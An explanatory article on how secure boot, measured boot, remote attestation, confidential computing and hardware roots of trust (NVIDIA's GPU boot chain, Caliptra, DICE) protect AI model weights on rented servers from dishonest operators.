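# Secure Boot, Attestation and Hardware Key Protection for AI Accelerators

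## What an AI server runs before the model, and how it can be checked

Secure boot, attestation and hardware key protection are used to check what software a computer is running and to withhold secrets from it until that check is done. In AI they mostly apply to accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of AI models, and to the servers that house them. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). An accelerator has small controllers of its own, which run software called firmware beneath the operating system. Programs reach the accelerator through a driver, which is part of the operating system. Whoever controls the machine can try to alter any of this software. Secure boot stops a device from running unauthorised firmware when it starts, and attestation lets the device prove to a remote party what it started with. Key protection withholds the cryptographic keys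 to a model or dataset until that proof passes a check.

Personal computers have had versions of secure boot, attestation and hardware key protection for years. With AI, there is also a single very valuable file, the model's weights, which the owner often needs to run on somebody else's hardware.

### A model on a rented server

Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to run it on a rented eight-GPU server whose operator it does not fully trust. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, fill 1 terabyte. At one byte per weight, that is a trillion weights, which is large but not extreme. According to NVIDIA, Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba has released openly, has 2.4 trillion. The company's weights would fit in the memory of NVIDIA's DGX B200 server, whose eight GPUs have 1,440 gigabytes in total.

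The company can encrypt the weights file before uploading it, which protects the weights on the disk and on the network but not while the model is running. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains, running a model means multiplying the actual values of weights and inputs, so the computation needs full access to both. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, is not yet practical at this scale, so the decryption key eventually has to reach the rented machine. According to *Security Model*, the AI company Cohere's documentation of an encrypted hosting service, an infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory unless special hardware protection prevents it.

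The company's customers also have data to protect, because their prompts and the model's answers pass through the same memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore distinguish the model owner, the data owner and the service provider, and want a design in which neither owner has to trust the other two parties.

### What runs before the model

An AI server runs a lot of other code before it loads the model. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* has about two dozen entries for one eight-GPU server. They include firmware for the CPU board and the GPUs, as well as for less obvious parts such as network cards, drives, signal repeaters and power supplies. The server then runs ordinary software. For a comparable server, Cisco lists an Ubuntu operating system, its kernel (the core that controls the hardware), the NVIDIA driver and a separate program that manages the links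 between GPUs.

The components differ a lot in what they would give an attacker. The table assumes that no further protection is in place.

| Component | What it does | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| CPU firmware (BIOS or UEFI) | Starts the processor and loads the operating system | Load an altered operating system and switch off later checks |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Administers the server remotely, even when it is switched off | Change CPU firmware and its settings, open a console on the host |
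| Host operating system and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) | Shares out memory and devices | Read weights and prompts from memory, change answers |
| GPU firmware | Sets up the GPU and its memory protections | Copy decrypted weights out of GPU memory, corrupt results |
| GPU driver | Sends code and data to the GPU | Read or replace whatever passes through, including the weights |
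| Network cards and drives | Move data in and out of the server | Read or write host memory directly, copy or corrupt files and traffic |
| Switches between CPU and GPUs, or between GPUs | Carry weights and intermediate results | Record or alter unencrypted traffic |

The BMC is a separate small computer on the server board, with its own memory and network connection. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers used control of a BMC to open a command line on the host operating system without a user's password and to switch off secure boot. InfoQ (2026) adds that such an attacker might keep access after the operating system is reinstalled, and that ordinary security monitoring may miss the attack because it operates above the BMC.

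Network cards and drives matter because they can use direct memory access, a standard feature that lets a device read and write the server's memory without involving the CPU. The risk from the switches depends on the GPU generation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that traffic over NVLink, the fast link between GPUs, stays unencrypted on Hopper GPUs even in the protected eight-GPU mode. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts it.

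Instead of stealing the weights, an attacker who controls the driver could change one answer in a thousand, and the company might never notice.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

All the checks depend on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same result. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, "hello" gives a 64-digit hexadecimal number beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. A whole firmware image also gives 64 digits, and changing any bit of it produces a different number. Engineers call a recorded hash of code or configuration a measurement.

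Anyone can compute a hash, so it shows nothing about who made the file. For that there are digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. Here is a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, with public key (33, 3) and private key 7. To sign a file whose hash is 4, the signer computes

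4⁷ mod 33 = 16,384 mod 33 = 16,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The signature is 16. The checker computes

16³ mod 33 = 4,096 mod 33 = 4,

which matches the hash. If somebody alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer fits, and making a new one takes the private key. With numbers this small anyone can work out the 7 from the factors of 33. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and many devices use elliptic curves instead.

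The checker still needs to know whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular party, and certificates can form a chain. For example, a GPU may present its public key with a certificate signed by the key that its manufacturer uses for that product line. The product-line key comes with a certificate signed by the manufacturer's root key, whose public half the checker already has from a source it trusts. The checker can accept the key of a GPU it has never seen before by verifying these two signatures. It should also check whether the manufacturer has revoked either certificate.

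A genuine signature can also be stale. An operator could record a good answer, tamper with the machine and replay the recording later. So the checker sends a nonce, an unpredictable number for use only once, and the device signs it along with its answer. If the checker sends 58213 and the signed answer contains 40977, the answer belongs to an earlier exchange (real nonces are much longer). The nonce shows that the device signed the answer recently, but the measurements inside it may date from the last start-up (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*).

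### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid. On the host, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the motherboard stores certificates that the CPU firmware uses to check the boot loader, a small program that loads the operating system. The kernel must pass a check next, and it then checks the drivers. The machine halts if the boot loader is unsigned or its certificate has been revoked. If a driver fails its check, the only effect may be that the driver is unavailable. The GPU separately checks its own firmware when it powers on.

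The first component to run is the root of trust, and nothing checks it. It is usually unchangeable code and keys in the silicon. If it is wrong, no later check can be relied on.

Measured boot records a measurement of each boot stage without necessarily blocking anything. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device whose start-up code, held in read-only memory, hashes the boot loader before running it. The boot loader then hashes the kernel. A malicious kernel therefore starts too late to prevent its own measurement, provided the earlier stages keep the record where the kernel cannot rewrite it. Servers usually keep it in a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that records boot measurements and holds keys for one machine, or in a virtual equivalent.

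Attestation takes the record to somebody else. The device signs a statement of its identity and measurements, and another party checks it.

Secure boot, measured boot and attestation do different things on the rented server, though people often confuse them. If a technician installs an altered kernel that has no valid signature, secure boot stops it from running. With measured boot alone, the kernel would run and leave an unexpected entry in the record. Attestation might lead the company to withhold the model key, but the kernel would still be running, with access to anything already on the machine.

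Secure boot will load a malicious driver if its signature is valid, which could happen if an attacker got into the vendor's build system. Wisehart (2026), in *Remote Attestation*, points to this as a case that measurement can catch, since the driver's hash differs from the expected one. Measurement can help even when no outside party requests attestation. The owner can have the TPM seal a disk key, or lock it to a chosen set of measurements, so that the disk stays locked after a bad start-up. If the company attested the server on Monday and a reboot on Tuesday loaded the bad driver, Monday's attestation would miss it, but the disk would still stay locked. The protection depends on a good list of expected hashes. If the vendor's official release is itself malicious and its hash is on the list, the measurements will match.

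Attestation is most useful when the operator lies. The operator might switch off secure boot, start the server with no protections, and send the company a status page that reports no problems. Secure boot can't block anything while it is off, and the local record may be accurate, but the company sees only what the operator forwards. The operator still cannot forge a fresh attestation report with a signature that traces back to the manufacturer's root key.

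None of this covers a break-in after start-up. Wisehart leaves that to other security software, and attestation can at best show that such software was running when the machine booted.

### Who checks the evidence and who acts on it

Much of the field now uses the vocabulary from the document Birkholz and colleagues wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most internet standards. The device that produces the evidence is the attester. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, which are known-good measurements, usually from the manufacturer. The relying party acts on the result. In one of their examples, which is close to the rented server case, a service holds the key to an encrypted model and releases it to a device only after successful attestation. For the company, the relying party is its key service, and the verifier could be its own software or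 someone else's service.

The messages can travel in two ways. In the passport model, the server gets a result from the verifier and shows it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier. The passport model saves work because the server can reuse a result, but that result can go out of date, so the relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept.

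An eight-GPU server also fits what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device, in which several parts each produce evidence and one of them collects it. All the parts have to pass, because a single GPU that fails may hold an eighth of the model's weights.

The verifier also becomes a target, because anyone who can change its reference values or rules can make it accept a machine it should reject, without touching that machine.

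### Keeping the operator out of memory

Even a genuine, correctly signed and fully measured host operating system lets its administrator read the memory of the programs it runs. The company therefore needs to decrypt the weights in memory that the administrator cannot read.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as an environment where outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code. Outsiders include the host operating system, the system administrators and the owner of the hardware. The group defines confidential computing as computation in a hardware-based TEE that can attest to its state.

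AI servers usually use a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a whole virtual machine inside a CPU's TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), the CPU gives each CVM its own temporary key, and hardware in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend the protected area to their own memory, but only when used with a CVM.

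In this mode, the company no longer has to trust the host operating system, hypervisor or network card to keep the weights secret. It shouldn't have to trust the BMC either, since Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block the BMC's paths to a customer's data. The company still depends on the CPU, the GPU and its firmware, and everything inside the CVM, including its own kernel and the GPU driver. Gu and colleagues stress that the CVM has full privileges to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the CVM also defeats the GPU's protection. Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that Linux developers traditionally worried about malicious programs and a limited set of outside attackers, but now have to consider attacks on the CVM's kernel from the host.

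A TPM cannot replace a TEE, and Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* criticizes the interchangeable use of the two terms. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's comparison, a typical TPM protects only keys. It cannot run arbitrary programs, so it cannot run a model.

A TPM belongs to one machine, where it holds keys and keeps the boot record. A hardware security module (HSM) also holds keys, but usually for many machines. It is tamper-resistant and uses the keys on request without revealing them. For the 1-terabyte model, the TPM would sit in the rented server and help show how that server started, while the HSM would sit behind the company's key service and protect the key that unlocks the model key.

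Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a key service can have a policy of decrypting only for a TEE that has passed attestation. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, likewise calls for decryption to be tied cryptographically to attestation in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*. It also finds that mature software for doing this is lacking, and that confidential computing alone is not enough to secure a whole system.

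### Which attackers the designs assume

The usual threat model assumes a powerful attacker. In the model for NVIDIA's GPUs, as Gu and colleagues summarise it, the adversary controls the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices. The adversary may also reach the GPU through the BMC, replace its firmware, watch and alter traffic between CPU and GPU, move a GPU from one virtual machine to another, or remove it from the server. These capabilities cover most of what a dishonest operator with ordinary tools could do.

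This protection does not cover denial of service. The operator can always cut the power or the network, and cryptography cannot prevent that. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the keys protecting the CVM and GPU memory are temporary and disappear when the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets, so an interruption should stop the company's service without exposing its weights.

The Confidential Computing Consortium also excludes tampering with the CPU during manufacture and laboratory attacks on the silicon, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. Its list does cover simpler physical attacks, including removing memory chips to read them and attaching a recorder to a bus. Vendors differ on which physical attacks they cover, and the consortium acknowledges that some cases are unclear, particularly attacks that replace new data with old. A TEE keeps its contents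 secret only if nobody can infer them from side effects such as timing or power use, and researchers have managed to do so on several products.

The consortium says it aims to make an attack not "economically or logically viable", but concedes that nation states may judge this differently. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, strongly recommends confidential computing for weights that state-backed thieves might want, using a TEE with protections against physical attack. A company whose models are valuable enough to attract such thieves is therefore relying on the hardware to stop the attackers that the usual threat model covers least.

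## How a GPU verifies its own firmware at power-on

The GPUs in the rented server start checking their own firmware as soon as they have power, without help from the host CPU. NVIDIA's version of this process is the best documented among AI accelerator makers, partly because its Linux drivers take part in it and much of their source code is public.

### Read-only memory and fuses

The chain has to start with code that nobody can replace. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, this code is hardwired into read-only memory on the chip, known as the boot ROM. The manufacturer fixes its contents in the circuitry, so no write operation can change them. NVIDIA therefore can't repair a mistake in this code on chips it has already sold. The ROM also fixes which signature algorithms the chip can use for its first check, which will matter if the industry has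 to replace RSA.

The boot code needs a way to determine whose signatures to accept. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes the method for BlueField, the company's line of network processors. The public key is stored outside the chip, where anyone could replace it, so the ROM code hashes the key and compares the result with a hash stored in the chip's fuses. If the hashes match, the ROM code uses the key to check the first code it loads from external storage. Storing the hash instead of the key saves many fuses, since a SHA-256 hash is one-twelfth the length of a 3,072-bit RSA key.

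A fuse here is a microscopic element that the chip can permanently alter with electricity. Suppose an intact fuse reads as 0 and a blown one as 1. An attacker can't turn a 1 back into a 0, but might try to blow more fuses until the stored hash matches a different key. About half of the hash's 256 bits are already 1, and the new key's hash would need a 1 in each of those positions. The chance of this is about one in 2¹²⁸ for any given key. Chipmakers can also disable further fuse programming.

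According to an NVIDIA attestation advisory, the company's diagnostic process can blow fuses on certain Hopper GPUs already in use to permanently disable faulty memory channels. The GPU keeps working, but its measurements change, so it may fail attestation even though it is genuine.

### Ampere's sequence of controllers and loaders

On Ampere, the data-centre generation before Hopper, NVIDIA divided the work among several small controllers, which the kernel documentation calls Falcon cores. One, the GPU system processor (GSP), runs the resource manager firmware, which also initialises the GPU. Another is SEC2, a security controller.

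Code on these controllers runs at different privilege levels. "Heavy secure" code has access to almost everything on the chip, and the hardware checks the code's signature. "Light secure" code has fewer rights, and a controller already running heavy-secure code has to check and load it.

The driver on the CPU coordinates this process. It extracts firmware from the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card, and sets a controller's registers so that the controller copies in an image and its boot ROM verifies the image. The GSP first runs a heavy-secure program called FWSEC, which sets up a write-protected memory region, something the host CPU is not allowed to do. The driver then loads a program called Booter onto SEC2. SEC2's boot ROM checks Booter, and Booter checks the resource manager and starts it on the GSP.

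Next, SEC2 needs its own run-time software, which is light-secure code. The CPU can't load light-secure code, and the resource manager can't either because it runs in light-secure mode itself. The driver therefore has the GSP temporarily run a heavy-secure program that loads SEC2's software. The GSP then resumes running the resource manager.

This process can confuse even kernel developers. When Zhi Wang submitted a short description of the Ampere sequence in June 2026, Courbot (2026) asked on the kernel mailing list whether its first line named the wrong controller. The line named the right one, but Courbot had taken it to refer to FWSEC, which Wang had left out for simplicity.

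### Hopper, Blackwell and the Foundation Security Processor

With Hopper, NVIDIA replaced most of this with one dedicated controller, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* calls it the GPU's internal root of trust. Gu and colleagues reconstructed much the same sequence by tracing the driver on a server with H100s, which are Hopper GPUs. Put together, the two accounts give these steps:

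1. The FSP's boot ROM checks the FSP's own firmware and starts it. Meanwhile the driver reads a status register every 10 milliseconds and gives up after 5 seconds, according to driver source code from NVIDIA (2026).
2. The driver places two more firmware images in ordinary system memory and sends the FSP a "chain of trust" message. The message gives the address of the first image, its SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a 3,072-bit signature. It also gives the address of the start-up settings.
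3. The FSP copies the first image and checks its signature. If the check passes, the image starts running.
4. This image, called the FMC, reserves GPU memory for the resource manager, copies it there and checks it in turn.
5. The FMC starts the resource manager on the GSP.

The kernel documentation expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller", while Gu and colleagues expand it as "First Mutable Code". The second name describes the FMC's role better, since it is the first code on the GSP that NVIDIA can change after manufacture.

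The hash, key and signature total 48 + 384 + 384 = 816 bytes. Because the message includes the public key, the FSP must compare that key with something already in the chip. Otherwise, an attacker could sign malicious firmware with a new key and send both. The kernel documentation does not describe this comparison, but Nertney and Mandakolathur write that secure boot verifies that NVIDIA signed the firmware. The obvious method would be to check the key against a hash stored in fuses, as BlueField does.

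The copying in step 3 also matters because the images start out in system memory that the host can alter. If the FSP checked an image there, the operator could replace it before the FSP loaded it. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that once the firmware has loaded, hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset. The signature shows only where the code came from, so the running firmware may still have bugs that an attacker could find.

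A malicious driver can send the wrong image, or none, and leave the GPU unusable, but it can't make the FSP run unsigned code. On the rented server, the driver that sends the message runs inside the CVM of the company renting the server. NVIDIA usually bundles the FMC and the resource manager with the driver, so the renting company picks their versions when it picks its driver. The operator has more influence over the firmware in the board's flash memory, including the FSP's firmware.

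The evidence for this sequence is better for Hopper than for Blackwell. The kernel documentation describes a new open-source driver, which Hubbard (2026) reported in February had been tested only on Ampere and Blackwell RTX cards. Hubbard added that Hopper data-centre GPUs "might work" and that work on Blackwell data-centre GPUs remained to be done. Experiments by Gu and colleagues provide the missing evidence for the Hopper H100, but not for the Blackwell B200.

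### The external root-of-trust chip

Some boards have a second root of trust outside the GPU, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736 controller. An answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, in a thread about how SEC2 relates to the root of trust inside the GPU, lists the order of the chain as external chip, FSP, GSP, SEC2. Gu and colleagues attribute the answer to an NVIDIA engineer.

The external chip starts first, checks the FSP's firmware and loads it. The FSP's boot ROM then checks the firmware again. Checking twice helps if one chip has a flaw in its checking code, but not if an attacker has stolen a signing key that both chips accept.

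Someone in the thread asked why the board needs an external chip when the FSP can do the job. The engineer replied that the external chip controls the flash memory and its updates, so it makes sense for it to read and check the contents too. It can also report on itself and the flash contents through a separate management channel, without going through the GPU's driver. The engineer considers the external chip the real root because it starts everything else, but concedes that there is a case for the FSP.

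Whether a GPU has an external root of trust varies by product. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists separate external roots of trust for the GPU tray, the BMC and the CPU firmware. For GB200 systems, which use Blackwell GPUs, a guide from NVIDIA (2025) lists them for the BMCs, the CPUs and some programmable chips, but not for the GPUs. That may mean these GPUs rely on the FSP alone, though a firmware list is weak evidence for a hardware design.

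The extra chip also makes maintenance harder. On the DGX H100 and H200, its new firmware takes effect only after someone cuts all power to the server, for example by unplugging every power supply, according to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*. Dell's *PowerEdge: XE8640 GPU ERoT Update Failed* describes an H100 server on which the update fails while host secure boot is on, because the Linux kernel then restricts direct access to PCI devices. Dell's solution is to turn off secure boot, install the update and turn secure boot back on. An honest operator may therefore have a good reason to turn off host secure boot temporarily.

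### What outsiders still cannot see

Published descriptions differ on which engine sets up confidential mode and performs attestation. Gu and colleagues report that speakers in a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference assigned both jobs to the FSP. NVIDIA's patents assign both to SEC2. According to the forum answer, a dedicated part of the GSP's firmware signs the attestation messages.

The kernel documentation gives some support to the FSP account of the mode, because it lists confidential computing among the settings that software can query or change through the FSP. Each setting has an active value for the current boot and a stored one for later boots. But this does not settle the question, because the FSP could manage the setting while SEC2 creates the protected memory.

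Gu and colleagues argue that the division of labour doesn't affect security, since the FSP and SEC2 are both inside the trusted boundary. That seems right for a customer who only wants to keep the operator out, but it is less useful for judging how serious a particular bug is. The resource manager is a large program that handles requests from the driver, and a flaw in it would be more worrying if the processor running it could also access the key that signs attestation reports.

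It is also unclear how SEC2 starts. According to the forum answer, it starts after the GSP, but the hand-over happens inside the GPU, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it. They also found signs in the driver that, from Blackwell onwards, SEC2 can start the GSP much as the FSP does. According to the kernel documentation, however, SEC2 has no part in the Hopper and Blackwell sequence. The two accounts may cover different products, or one may describe an optional route. Outsiders can't check because the GPU-side code is proprietary, unlike that of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust.

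Vera Rubin is the generation now shipping, and NVIDIA says its seven new chips are in full production. NVIDIA also says Vera Rubin's confidential computing covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs. This wider coverage doesn't show how each GPU checks its firmware.

Agrawal (2026) submitted a Linux patch for a change in how "Blackwell-Next" GPUs start up. These GPUs signal to the host that their memory is ready through a register defined by CXL, an industry standard for connecting processors and devices, whereas the GB200 used a register of NVIDIA's own. NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations* lists the patch as a requirement for giving virtual machines direct use of GPUs on the Vera platform, so "Blackwell-Next" is presumably Rubin. The patch does not affect signature checks.

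Rubin probably keeps the FSP. A code comment quoted by Tabi (2026) describes FSP start-up as the method for "Hopper and later", although another developer pointed out that Ada, a GPU generation from about the same time as Hopper, does not use it. NVIDIA's 2026 driver source describes the FSP interface only for Hopper and Blackwell, so a company renting Rubin GPUs cannot assume the details are the same.

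### Old firmware with valid signatures

Firmware keeps its valid signature even after someone finds a security flaw in it. For example, the UAE Cyber Security Council warned of a flaw in the management controller of NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper board, the HGX. The flaw was rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity and affected firmware versions 1.3.0 to 1.5.0. Someone with administrator access to the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) could use it to gain administrator access to the GPU board's controller, and possibly run code there. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.6.0, but a dishonest operator already controls the BMC and could try to reinstall 1.5.0. A signature check alone would not prevent this, because NVIDIA signed that version too.

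Rollback protection adds a version check. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* sets out the details for the company's automotive chips. Each firmware image has a version number S inside the part that the signature covers, so nobody can edit it without breaking the signature. The chip has a minimum version H in its fuses. The rule is

if S < H, stop; if S ≥ H, continue.

For NVIDIA's own firmware, H is the sum of a number NVIDIA sets at the factory and a number software can increase while the chip is in use. If the first is 3 and the second is 2, H is 5, so firmware version 4 won't start. Version 6 will start, and it can then blow one more fuse to raise H to 6, after which version 5 won't start either.

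The factory number is stored in ordinary binary, so 7 fuses can represent any value from 0 to 127. The field number is stored as a count of blown fuses, because it has to go up by one at a time and blown fuses can't be restored. In binary, going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean restoring two of them. Counting uses more fuses than binary, and 32 fuses allow only 32 increases over the life of the chip.

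A mistake with the fuses is permanent, so the software checks the voltage and temperature before blowing any. If the chip has two copies of its boot firmware, the software raises the minimum allowed firmware version only to the lower of their versions, so that the spare copy still starts. It can also lock the fuses before the operating system takes over. Otherwise malicious software could raise the minimum above every existing version and leave the chip unable to start.

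It is safer for the loader to check an image's version before running it than for the image to check itself. With a self-check, the chip is already running the old code that the check is supposed to keep out. On the automotive chips, most of NVIDIA's firmware gets both checks. The firmware for Falcon controllers, the same family that Ampere GPUs use, gets only the self-check, and NVIDIA lists the loader's check as still "to be determined".

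NVIDIA has published a firmware rollback limit for Hopper data-centre boards without describing any mechanism that enforces it. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that rolling back from HGX firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported" for operators who use its confidential computing features. This could mean that the hardware blocks the rollback or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong. Nertney and Mandakolathur include software rollback among the attacks that confidential mode should withstand, which makes a hardware block more likely. However, the fix came in 1.6.0 and the stated limit starts at 1.8.0, so the limit does not rule out a rollback from 1.7.1 to 1.5.0, which lacks the fix. The company should therefore set its own minimum version and check the version in the attestation report against it before releasing the model key.

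A strict rollback limit also stops honest operators from undoing a bad update by reinstalling the previous version. Version 1.6.0 fixed the management controller, but in Protected PCIe, the confidential mode that covers all eight Hopper GPUs together, a GPU could lose its connection to the CPU during start-up. NVIDIA recommends 1.7.0 to avoid this. An operator who hit the problem before 1.7.0 came out might well have wanted to go back to 1.5.0. A strict limit would have blocked this, and the operator's server would have been secure but unreliable at start-up.

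Smaller components have similar limits. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* warns that DGX H100 and H200 operators cannot downgrade the retimers (signal repeaters) from firmware bundle 26.07.2 to an earlier one, even though both bundles contain the same version of the retimer firmware. NVIDIA calls this a design limitation. Operators also can't change the GPU firmware alone to isolate a problem, because they have to update the whole GPU tray together. Updating the tray takes about 11 minutes, while updating the components on the CPU side takes more than an hour.

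### Locking the debug modes

Engineers normally debug a faulty chip through JTAG, a hardware interface for inspecting and controlling a chip's internals. An operator could use the same access to read the weights. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU disables JTAG in confidential mode. It also disables its performance counters, which could reveal something about the customer's program. Developers who need the counters can use CC-DevTools, a separate mode that re-enables them and keeps the encryption. The company should check that its rented GPUs are in full confidential mode, since it can't tell from encrypted traffic alone which mode is active.

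Firmware signed for debugging is another possible way to attack the chip. NVIDIA's guides show package names containing "prod-signed" or "dbg-signed". A production chip has to treat the two differently, or an operator with a debug package could disable the other protections. BlueField processors report a life-cycle state for this sort of purpose, and "GA Secured" means secure boot is on.

NVIDIA also issues debug tokens for GB200 systems. Its guide requires the operator to remove any token after use and to reset the permanent storage of the CPU and both management controllers to factory condition, because changes made during debugging might otherwise survive into normal use. The operator has to run the command that the guide gives for each reset.

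## Root-of-trust designs from Caliptra, cloud providers and other chipmakers

NVIDIA keeps its GPU root of trust proprietary, so outsiders have had to work out its design from driver code. Caliptra is an attempt to develop a root of trust in public, as a small block of circuitry with its own processor and firmware that chipmakers can build into a larger chip such as a CPU, GPU or network card. AMD, Google and Microsoft announced it in 2022, and NVIDIA joined later. According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, Google and Microsoft each wanted a different root of trust in their own and their suppliers' chips, and AMD wanted them to agree on one.

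Anyone can use the Caliptra design or contribute to it. However, the four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote and control who may use the Caliptra name, according to *Caliptra* (2025) by CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts the project.

### What Caliptra contains and what it leaves out

The core of Caliptra has a small processor, a boot ROM, engines for hashing, encryption and signatures, and a key vault. The vault holds secrets in numbered slots. Firmware can tell the signature engine to sign with the key in a particular slot, but it can't read the key. Most of the circuitry is for cryptography. In the figures Kelly (2025) presented for Microsoft, the elliptic-curve engine alone is more than twice the size of the main processor.

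Caliptra's specification, circuit design, ROM code and firmware are all public. The circuit design is also source code, which software tools turn into a physical layout. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* calls for chipmakers to adopt all of this without modification. They still have to fit the block into a particular factory's process, add physical defences and analogue parts, test and initialise each finished chip, handle certification, and keep each chip's secret safe during manufacture.

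Chipmakers can use Caliptra in passive or subsystem mode. In passive mode, the rest of the chip boots through its own process and reports measurements to Caliptra, which records and signs them. In subsystem mode, added in version 2, Caliptra also manages secure boot for the whole chip, with a second controller for the chipmaker's own firmware. A GPU could therefore contain Caliptra and still depend on the vendor's closed code to control what runs.

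### Caliptra's cold boot

A cold boot is a start from power-off. Each chip has a 512-bit unique device secret in its fuses, in encrypted form. The ROM specification for CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* gives a long sequence of steps, which comes down to these:

1. The ROM code clears the working memory and tests each cryptographic engine on inputs with known answers.
2. The hardware decrypts the device secret into the key vault, along with "field entropy", a random value that the chip's owner can add after purchase. It then clears the decryption key and its working copies of the fuse values.
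3. The ROM code derives the manufacturer's identity key from the device secret and erases the secret. It mixes in the field entropy to derive a second identity key, for the owner, and uses the manufacturer's key to sign a certificate for it. Then it erases the manufacturer's private key.
4. A firmware bundle arrives. The ROM code hashes the bundle's list of vendor keys and compares the result with a hash in the fuses. It also checks that nobody has revoked the key in use.
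5. The ROM code checks the vendor's and the owner's signatures on the bundle's header. The header contains a hash of the table of contents, which contains a hash of each firmware image, so these signatures cover everything.
6. If the firmware's security version is below the minimum in the fuses, the boot fails.
7. The ROM code measures the first firmware stage, derives a key for it, certifies that key and starts the stage.

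Requiring signatures from both the vendor and the owner, usually the data-centre operator, protects each from the other. On the rented server, the vendor's signature stops the operator from loading altered firmware, and the operator's signature stops anyone who has stolen the vendor's key from loading their own firmware. The ROM code requires a specific owner key only if the fuses contain a hash of that key. Otherwise, it accepts the owner key that comes with the bundle and records it in the certificate.

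A chipmaker can also blow a fuse that disables the version check. Caliptra includes the state of that fuse in its measurements, so the company renting the server could refuse to send its model key to a chip with no rollback protection.

### Deriving a key from the firmware

Steps 3 and 7 follow a method called DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group. Each boot stage gets a secret that depends on the previous stage's secret and on a hash of the new stage's code:

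next secret = KDF(current secret, hash of next code)

A key derivation function (KDF) is one-way, so nobody can recover the input secret from its output. The device then runs each secret through the KDF again, with a fixed label instead of a hash, and uses the result to generate a key pair. The previous stage's private key signs a certificate that contains the new public key and the new code's hash. A verifier can follow these certificates back to the manufacturer, as with the certificate chains described earlier.

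Here is a toy version with two firmware stages. The KDF multiplies the secret by the hash and takes the remainder after dividing by 101. The private key is the secret, and the public key is 2 raised to that power, mod 101. The device starts with the secret 23. In the second column, one byte of the first stage is different, which changes its hash from 17 to 30.

| | Genuine firmware | One byte changed |
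|---|---|---|
| Hash of stage 1 | 17 | 30 |
| Stage 1 secret | 23 × 17 mod 101 = 88 | 23 × 30 mod 101 = 84 |
| Stage 1 public key | 2⁸⁸ mod 101 = 92 | 2⁸⁴ mod 101 = 31 |
| Hash of stage 2 | 41 | 41 |
| Stage 2 secret | 88 × 41 mod 101 = 73 | 84 × 41 mod 101 = 10 |
| Stage 2 public key | 2⁷³ mod 101 = 48 | 2¹⁰ mod 101 = 14 |

The second stage is identical in both columns but gets a different key because its secret is derived from the altered first stage's secret. Malware in the first stage can't sign as the genuine version, since a signature made with secret 84 fails against public key 92. To get the genuine secret, 88, it would need the starting secret, which the ROM code has already used and erased. In the toy version, malware could recover the starting secret, 23, by dividing 84 by 30 (mod 101), but a real KDF prevents this.

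The altered firmware still gets a valid certificate, but the certificate lists the firmware's hash as 30, so the verifier can reject the firmware. This check matters mainly for firmware with a valid signature, because secure boot blocks firmware without one.

Like any boot measurement, DICE cannot detect a compromise that happens after start-up. An attacker who took over stage 1 while it was running could use its secret to impersonate any stage 2 on that chip. Caliptra limits the damage by withholding stage 1's secret from the main firmware that runs later. Once the vendor fixes the flaw, the new firmware has a new hash and therefore a new key, and verifiers can stop accepting the old key.

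Caliptra derives a signing key from the code's hash, the version numbers, the vendor's and owner's keys, and whether debugging is on, so a chip with its debug port open can't produce the same signatures as a locked one.

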